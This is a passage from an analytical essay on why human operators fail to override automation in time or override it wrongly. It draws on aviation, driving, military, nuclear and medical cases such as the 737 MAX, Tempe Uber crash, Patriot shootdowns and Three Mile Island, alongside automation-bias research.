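As a rough model, suppose that the load on the wheel is proportional to the distance from correct trim and to the square of airspeed. Flight 302 was travelling at 267 knots when MCAS first acted and at about 340 when the first officer tried the wheel. A crew that cut the motor after three seconds and turned the wheel at once would face a mis-trim of 0.81 degrees at 267 knots. A crew that let MCAS run for nine seconds and tried the wheel at 340 knots would face

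(2.43 / 0.81) × (340 / 267)² = 3.0 × 1.62 ≈ 4.9

times the load. The model ignores the pull on the column and the change in correct trim as the aircraft speeds up. Still, it shows how a delay in diagnosis can turn a control that one pilot can move into one that two cannot.

A designer could test the trim wheel at moderate speed with the aircraft nearly in trim, separately test how quickly pilots diagnose a runaway stabiliser, and find both results acceptable. Those tests would miss the case where pilots diagnose the runaway only after the aircraft is too fast and too far out of trim for them to turn the wheel.

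Both Ethiopian pilots had to pull on the control column to keep the nose up, so neither could easily spare two hands for the trim wheel. Easing off the column would have reduced the load on the jackscrew, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield.

Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2023), criticised the Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the crash, but reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role.

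The flight data give this criticism some support. During the captain's nine-second input, the thumb switches were restoring trim at about 0.2 units per second. At that rate, trimming for another 11 seconds before disconnecting the motor would have returned the stabiliser to 4.6 units. The crew could also have reduced thrust to limit the loads on the tail. But the captain would have had to know to keep trimming while dealing with a shaking column, false airspeed readings and a ground-proximity warning. A means of override that depends on a correct diagnosis under those conditions is a weak safeguard, even if it is physically available.

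Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited its movement so that pilots can always override it with the column, which lets them hold the nose up without first working out what is wrong.

### Qantas flight 72

In the 737, the control column moves the elevator through cables and hydraulics. In an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends a signal to computers, which calculate how far to move the elevator. The computers enforce limits such as a maximum angle of attack, so they can block a pilot's command or issue one of their own. This usually protects the aircraft, but it depends on the computers having correct data.

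On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief, false spikes in several measurements, including angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight computers could normally filter out such spikes by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds after one appeared. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it as a valid reading.

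The flight control computers then responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and commanded the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but at first nothing seemed to happen because the protection had authority over his input. The false command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft then responded to him, and he recovered after losing 650 feet. A second, smaller dive followed a few minutes later.

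The captain noticed the dive and made the right input almost immediately, but the sudden movement had already thrown unbelted people and loose objects against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt. His override stopped the descent, but no pilot could have reacted in time to prevent those injuries.

### Remote links

A remote operator has a further problem, because the picture she sees is already old and her command takes time to arrive. While a vehicle moves at speed v, it covers

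d = v × (t(video) + t(person) + t(command))

before it begins to respond to something the camera has seen. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and her command takes 0.1 seconds to return. These are assumed values, since delay varies with the network and the equipment. At 30 m/s the link alone accounts for 9 metres of travel. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it would cut the time available for a takeover from 5.1 to 4.8 seconds and raise the share of drivers who brake too late from 7.6 to about 9 per cent.

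Delay does more harm to continuous steering than to a single stop command. An operator who steers from a delayed image may keep correcting an error that the vehicle has already corrected, which makes the vehicle weave. This is one reason to let remote staff stop the vehicle or choose between routes, but leave the steering to the vehicle.

If the link breaks, the vehicle has to act without the operator. It first has to detect the loss, and it cannot treat every late message as a broken link, so it has to wait before responding. A car travelling at 30 m/s that waits one second and then brakes at 8 m/s² covers 30 metres while waiting and another 56 while braking, a total of 86 metres. Stopping may be the wrong response on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

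Distance can rule out human control. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a radio signal took a little over 11 minutes to reach Earth, and the descent through the atmosphere took about seven. By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes.

### Too fast, or too late to undo

Some processes on Earth are also too fast for a person to intervene, as Bainbridge argued for reactor failures that develop in seconds. A car's airbag inflates within about a twentieth of a second of being triggered. The shortest average takeover time in the driving studies, 0.69 seconds, is more than 10 times as long. A person can override an airbag only in advance, for example by switching it off before putting a rear-facing child seat in front of it. She then has to predict when the airbag would do harm, and remember to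 switch it back on.

Airbag deployment is also irreversible. Irreversibility can shorten the time budget even when a process is slow. If an automated gun fires a shell that takes 30 seconds to reach its target, the time budget ends when the gun fires. An operator who sees the mistake one second later cannot stop the shell, even though it won't land for another 29 seconds.

Rules that require a person to be able to stop a machine can overlook this point of no return. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a 2012 US military directive under which a weapon that cannot complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions should either end the attack or ask the operator for further input. A missile that accepts new instructions in flight could do this until shortly before impact, but a shell could do it only before firing. When an action cannot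 be stopped once it starts, the only useful override is a veto, and the operator has to judge the machine's choice before she can see any of its effects.

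## Why do operators let a machine's wrong action stand?

An operator with enough time and a working control may still let a harmful action go ahead. She may not be watching when the machine goes wrong, she may watch but misunderstand what it is doing, or she may notice signs that it is wrong and give them too little weight. Accident reports often call all three "overreliance", although they are failures at different steps toward a correct override.

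### Not looking

Attention to a dull display declines quickly. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half hour.

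People also miss things because they are rare, even without fatigue. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Dangerous failures of a good automated system are much rarer than that.

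The founding experiment on automation complacency shows that a reliable machine and competing work can make people miss failures they could otherwise detect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 24 people keep a target centred, manage fuel and watch engine gauges at the same time on a computer. An automated routine corrected either 14 or 9 of the 16 gauge malfunctions in each 10-minute block, and the participants had to catch the rest. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated for others.

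Participants caught 82 per cent of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when its reliability was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a follow-up experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. This suggests that participants in the constant-reliability condition had learned that their attention was more useful elsewhere.

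Operators who rarely check a reliable machine may be acting sensibly. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a low detection rate does not prove complacency, because someone with several displays should look at the most reliable one least often, and will then miss some of its failures. To prove complacency, an experimenter has to show that people check less than they should. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did this with 24 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. They compared the readings each student checked with those needed to verify the aid's diagnosis, and found that students generally checked too few. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

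People rarely see such failures in everyday use of a machine. If a car makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 trips, about 99 per cent of owners will have seen none after 100 trips. But after 100 trips without an error, an owner can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 in 100. She may therefore become convinced that the car is safe long before she has good evidence that it is.

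How long she looks away at a time also matters. Suppose an operator looks away for L seconds, then watches for R seconds, and repeats this. If a hazard is visible for w seconds before it is too late to act, the chance that she misses it completely is

P(missed) = (L − w) / (L + R) when L is greater than w, and 0 otherwise.

An operator who looks away from the road a third of the time, for 6 seconds at a time, would miss 22 per cent of hazards that are visible for 2 seconds. If the same share of time were split into 3-second glances away, the operator would miss 11 per cent, and with 1.5-second glances, none. These figures assume that any look at the road, however short, is enough to recognise the hazard.

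### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
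|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
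| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Starts to steer away |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

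NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop. Two seconds is less than the average takeover time in the driving studies, but many of those drivers had been busy with something else, and the manufacturers' drivers on real roads took less than half as long. Braking too late to stop could still have reduced the speed of the impact.

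The operator's phone was streaming a video for the whole trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. Her last long glance down lasted from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact, so she was looking down throughout the period when braking could have prevented the crash.

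The operator could respond when the car prompted her. About 19 minutes before the emergency, an alert told her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control within 3 seconds. In the emergency, the car gave her no useful warning, so she could override the automation only if she was watching the road.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash cannot establish that automation led to the distraction, since people also use phones in ordinary cars. But she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode since her training, and those trips were uneventful. Uber's supervisors also rarely reviewed recordings from the camera facing her, so she had little reason to think anyone would notice if she stopped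 watching.

### Driver assistance in ordinary cars

Most cars sold with automated steering and speed control require the driver to supervise constantly, but owners get no formal training in how to do this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts that Tesla's then president tested Autopilot and reported that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls.

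The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nearly a thousand crashes in which drivers had reportedly been using Tesla's Autopilot and found, as Kahn and colleagues report, that foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it listed 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the impact. By then Tesla had recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts and checks, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate. In October 2025 it opened another, into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's more capable "Full Self-Driving" software. One question is whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene.

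Ford's BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Two Fords using it hit stationary cars in early 2024, killing three people. The NTSB's findings are in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

In the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) and following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked ahead three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. His glances at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds. His looks at the road were probably too brief for him to recognise a stopped car at night, even though, by the formula above, screen glances that short should never hide a hazard visible for 2 seconds.

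He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The car's monitoring software had also classed him as attentive, because it treated a driver as distracted only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away. Moments before the crash, another driver had changed lanes quickly to avoid the same obstacle.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about automation. The NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, was probably using her phone, and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. It attributed her distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise, but any of the other factors could have caused her to miss the stopped cars.

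These investigations cannot show how often drivers fail to override driver-assistance systems, because investigators study drivers who crashed and seldom those who intervened in time. The NTSB also concluded that NHTSA's data on crashes with partial automation are probably incomplete, because some manufacturers learn of crashes late and report them differently.

### Looking without understanding

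An automated system often has several modes, and the same control, or the absence of a signal, can mean different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator thinks the system is in one mode but it is in another.

On 6 July 2013, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 were approaching San Francisco too high. The pilot flying selected an automatic mode that began to increase thrust, then pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed, but he thought it still did. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before the crew reacted, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The pilots' displays showed everything they needed to see, but a falling speed is less alarming to a pilot who believes the throttle will correct it.

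Drivers can make the same mistake. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation counted 111 crashes in which a car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering. The problem was harder to notice in the BlueCruise cars. Above 65 mph, their adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for traffic ahead, did not respond to vehicles that it had never detected moving. Ford chose this so that the cars would not brake for signs and bridges. According to the NTSB, the owner's manual did not mention the restriction. A driver who saw a stationary car ahead could therefore lose some of her time to react by waiting for automatic braking that would not come.

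Loss of skill also makes it harder to recognise a machine's error. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls mostly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. They were weakest in the thinking a pilot needs to judge when to take over, which narrows Bainbridge's worry about manual skill.

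A study of colonoscopy suggests that a similar loss could happen within months. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

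The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the result. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI over the same months. Changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the difference. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to the markings. The study measured only how well they did without AI, not whether they could correct its mistakes.

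### Seeing the evidence and discounting it

In the complacency experiments, people could blame their misses on looking elsewhere. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested whether people would follow a machine against evidence they knew to be better. In a simulated flight task, eighty students had to respond to changes on a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced these changes and recommended responses. The experimenters told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

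When the aid failed to signal an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid facing the same events. Missing an event because the aid did not signal it is an error of omission. Following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, and students did this 65 per cent of the time when the aid recommended a wrong action. The experiment does not show how many of them had read the gauges first, so some of the commission errors may also have come from not looking.

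Airline pilots made similar errors when Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested 25 of them in a simulator. A message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine indications remained normal. The pilots had said that such a message alone would not justify shutting down an engine, but all those who responded to it shut the engine down. About two thirds of them later remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

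Doctors face the same problem when an AI system suggests a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

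Experience helped, but the most experienced group still gave the wrong answer on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

Training in AI may not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, while those given sound advice scored 85 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial was small and used written cases, so it cannot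 show how often doctors would notice the same errors while treating a patient.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong advice changed a correct judgement. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

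### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that can select and engage targets automatically while its crew monitors it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, did not respond to Patriot's query. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. The board noted that training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

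The F/A-18 case seems to have involved mode confusion as well. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer responding to a false missile track ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it launched missiles though nobody had ordered it to fire.

Crews had good reasons to trust Patriot. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), from the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco credit Patriot's automatic mode with successful engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. They attribute an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly forces to misclassified tracks. They also warn that air defence operators, as supervisors of automation, face the same loss of awareness and skill that Bainbridge described in process plants.

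The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so even a very rare classification error was likely to occur. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for an anti-radiation missile, it would produce about four false missile labels. If the enemy fired one real missile of that type in the same period, four of the five labels would be wrong. A crew trained to trust the labels would have had little sense of this, because the software could still be right about nearly every aircraft.

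But ignoring such a warning or waiting for more evidence was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed the crew.

### The cost of stopping a machine

A person who suspects an error must also consider what will happen to her if she is mistaken. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the machine is wrong, M the cost of letting a wrong action stand, and B the cost of stopping a correct one. Overriding has the lower expected cost when

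p > B / (B + M).

If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, she should intervene once p is above about 5 per cent. But the consequences for her may be different. If colleagues would blame her for a needless stop, but only half as much for an error that was mainly the machine's, M is half of B for her, and she has a personal reason to wait until p is above 67 per cent.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that such blame is plausible in medicine. They asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage. About 56 per cent found against the radiologist when no AI was involved, and 73 per cent did so when an AI system had detected the bleeding. When the AI had missed it too, 50 per cent did, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. A radiologist who expects this treatment has a reason to follow the machine when she is unsure,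 but the study did not test whether doctors change their decisions because of how jurors might react.

Institutions can also discount evidence that a machine is wrong. The UK Post Office prosecuted branch managers for theft and fraud because a faulty accounting system reported shortfalls. Kahn and colleagues cite 736 wrongful prosecutions, and observe that people found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were dishonest than that the system was wrong.

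### Is attention the common cause?

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention. When a machine is reliable and other tasks compete for attention, operators may not look at the raw information, or may look without fully processing it. Because the machine is usually right, this habit rarely has bad consequences, and it grows stronger with each uneventful day.

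Their review found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone did not remove complacency. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman found that air traffic controllers were more likely to miss a conflict between aircraft when an automated detection aid failed than when they worked without the aid. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

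Attention explains the gauge experiments and the Tempe crash well, but it is a less convincing explanation when people have examined the contrary evidence. In later experiments with the simulated life-support system, Manzey's group found that some participants had called up all the readings needed to expose a wrong diagnosis and still accepted it. They may have looked at the readings without taking them in, or understood them and decided that the aid was more likely to be right. Eye-tracking cannot easily distinguish these possibilities. The difference matters because prompting an operator to look again would help only if she had not taken the readings in.

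### More automation, worse failures

If automation draws people away from a task, a system that does more of the task should leave them less able to cope when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea by combining 18 experiments. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

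Average performance can conceal the effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose automation raises the success rate in routine cases from 95 to 99 per cent but lowers people's success rate in handling its failures from 80 to 40 per cent. If failures make up 1 per cent of cases, the overall success rate rises by about 3.6 percentage points, even though the share of failures that people mishandle rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse a mishandled failure is than a routine error.

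In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the result. They studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argued that results from simpler laboratory tasks, often performed by students, might not carry over to trained crews who use procedures and work as a team. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The two groups also disagreed about what should count as an automation failure. How well an operator copes might depend on whether the machine visibly stops working or keeps giving plausible but wrong advice.

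The trade-off is therefore a reasonable warning to designers, but they cannot use it to predict how a particular crew will perform. The power plant results suggest that training, procedures and teamwork may protect people from some of the effects of automation. They do not show that the same would hold for someone driving alone who has never practised for an automation failure.

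## Why do operators fight a machine that is acting correctly?

Operators who stop, reverse or push against a machine that is acting correctly may be reasoning sensibly from bad information. Under the rule given earlier, an operator should override once the machine is likely enough to be wrong to justify the risk of a needless stop. She will override a correct machine if something makes an error seem more likely than it is, or makes stopping seem less harmful than it is.

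### Alarms that are usually false

Most alarms for a rare danger are false, even if the detector is good. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real conflicts between aircraft and sounds wrongly in 1 per cent of harmless encounters, and that one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict. Then

P(real | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

and about 10 alarms in every 11 are false. An operator who has lived with this detector knows that she can usually ignore it without harm. But if ignoring a real conflict costs 1,000 times as much as responding to a false one, she should still respond every time.

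Many people respond to an alarm about as often as it has been right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found this pattern, called probability matching, in about 90 per cent of the participants in an experiment with alarms of varying reliability. If a quarter of alarms are real and a person responds to a random quarter of all alarms, she misses three in four real emergencies on average.

False alarms can also make operators trust a machine less when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a second system for faults. They distinguished compliance, which is acting when the aid sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on when it is quiet. Missed faults mainly reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

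The effect is not inevitable. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres, 45 per cent of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that controllers did not act on, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there ignored real conflicts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They had their own view of the traffic and could tell many of the false alerts from the real ones, which the students could not easily do. (Designers of automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighter aircraft set strict limits on nuisance activations because pilots would otherwise switch it off.)

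### Trusting yourself more than the machine

Whether an operator takes control depends on how much she trusts her own ability, as well as how much she trusts the machine. Lee and Moray showed this with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people could run the pumps and heater automatically or by hand. In their 1992 experiment, trust in the automatic controllers fell when faults occurred and took time to recover, but trust alone did not explain when people switched to manual control.

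*Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994) measured operators' self-confidence as well as their trust in the automation. People generally used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and took manual control when they trusted themselves more. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's habitual preference accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the study's three controllers.

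A person can judge a machine accurately and still override it wrongly. Suppose a driver knows that her car handles 95 per cent of motorway merges well. She thinks she handles 99 per cent well herself, but the true figure is 90. If she takes over at every merge, she will double the number of bad ones. Teaching her more about the car would not help, because she misjudges her own driving.

*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes the risk that a distrustful driver will keep control of an automated car even though the automation could drive more safely overall. It is hard to measure how often this happens on real roads, because once the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. In Wang and Zhou's 2026 recordings, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead in only about a third of the takeovers that were not part of a planned manoeuvre. Some of the others may have been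 unnecessary, but a cyclist, a faded lane marking or a car drifting in from the side can also justify a takeover. To label a takeover unnecessary, researchers would have to reconstruct the scene and simulate what the automation would have done next.

### Giving up on a machine after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called a related habit "algorithm aversion". In five studies, participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for tasks such as predicting how well business students would do from their applications. The human forecasts had errors 15 to 97 per cent larger than the model's, depending on the study. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model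 faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Later studies found limits to this result. In a 2018 follow-up by the same three researchers, about a third of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three quarters chose it when they could adjust the forecasts slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, although experts gave such advice less weight than lay people did. Germann and Merkle (2023) let participants choose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. They found no sign of aversion to the algorithm, and participants did not lose confidence in it after an error any faster than in the manager.

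All these participants chose a forecaster without time pressure. A pilot or plant operator decides on a single action within seconds, usually with some evidence of her own about whether it is right. Algorithm aversion may explain why people leave a machine off, or turn it off after a bad week. It explains less about the accidents described below, in which the operators had specific reasons to think that the machine, or the information it gave them, was wrong.

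### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back an automatic emergency cooling system while the reactor was losing water. About half the core melted. The main official account is the 1979 report of a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny.

The plant was a pressurised water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controls that pressure. Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as it should have, and the reactor shut down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and water and steam began to escape through it.

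Two minutes later, falling pressure started the emergency pumps, which correctly injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. About two and a half minutes after that, an operator shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

He did so because the water level in the pressuriser was high and rising. The operators had no instrument that measured the water in the reactor itself, and their training had taught them to use the pressuriser level as a guide and never to let the pressuriser fill completely, or "go solid". Without its steam cushion, a small change could cause a damaging swing in pressure. But the leak at the top of the pressuriser made the level misleading. Water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose as the reactor emptied. To the operators, the emergency pumps seemed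 to be overfilling the system.

The control panel reinforced this mistake. The light for the relief valve went out when the plant sent the valve a command to close, whether or not the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The heat of the pipe downstream of the valve could have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high readings there. Nobody blocked the leak for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

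The falling pressure was a sign of lost coolant, and the commission thought that the pressure and temperature readings together should have alerted the crew. It concluded that if they had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been "a relatively insignificant incident". But it also blamed their training, unclear procedures, the control room's design and the industry's failure to learn from an earlier event. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising. That reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

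### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but several of the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

This is a wrong override only in a loose sense, since Aegis neither recommended firing nor acted to prevent it. Its designers left people to identify aircraft. The crew replaced the system's correct data with their own account of events, and the captain acted on that account.

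The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows why the account was believable. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and F-14s had recently moved to that airfield. An operator then picked up a military identification code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airfield's distance instead of following the airliner.

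Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Toward the end, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it. He later said he had worked with the people making the reports and had no reason to doubt them.

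Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects or misreads information that does not fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, offers a more mechanical explanation. The airliner first had the track number 4474, but the computer network changed this to 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told, correctly, that it was descending. The change of numbers could explain that answer, but it is less clear that it explains the petty officer's repeated reports, which the official investigators said they could not reconcile with the recorded data.

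Senior officers also disagreed about whether the false reports mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, since even a climbing aircraft at that range could have attacked. The general in charge of US forces in the region thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had received the same F-14 identification, but its captain saw that the aircraft was climbing and gave off no fighter radar signals, and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had more accurate information.

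### When the correct action looks like a fault

When an operator has not noticed a danger, a machine's response to it can look like a malfunction. Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009 when its speed fell too low. The control column shook to warn that a stall was near, and the captain pulled back, stalling the wing. A device called a stick pusher then pushed the column forward to lower the nose and regain speed, but he pulled against it. The aircraft crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

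Near the ground, a control column that moves forward by itself seems to be steering the aircraft into the earth. Pilots are also well practised at pulling back to stop a descent. The NTSB attributed the captain's response to startle and confusion, and named that response as the probable cause. It also found that airline training had not prepared crews for an unexpected stall, and recommended that pilots practise with the stick pusher in a simulator. A pilot who first feels the pusher in an emergency has to work out its purpose while it is pushing against her.

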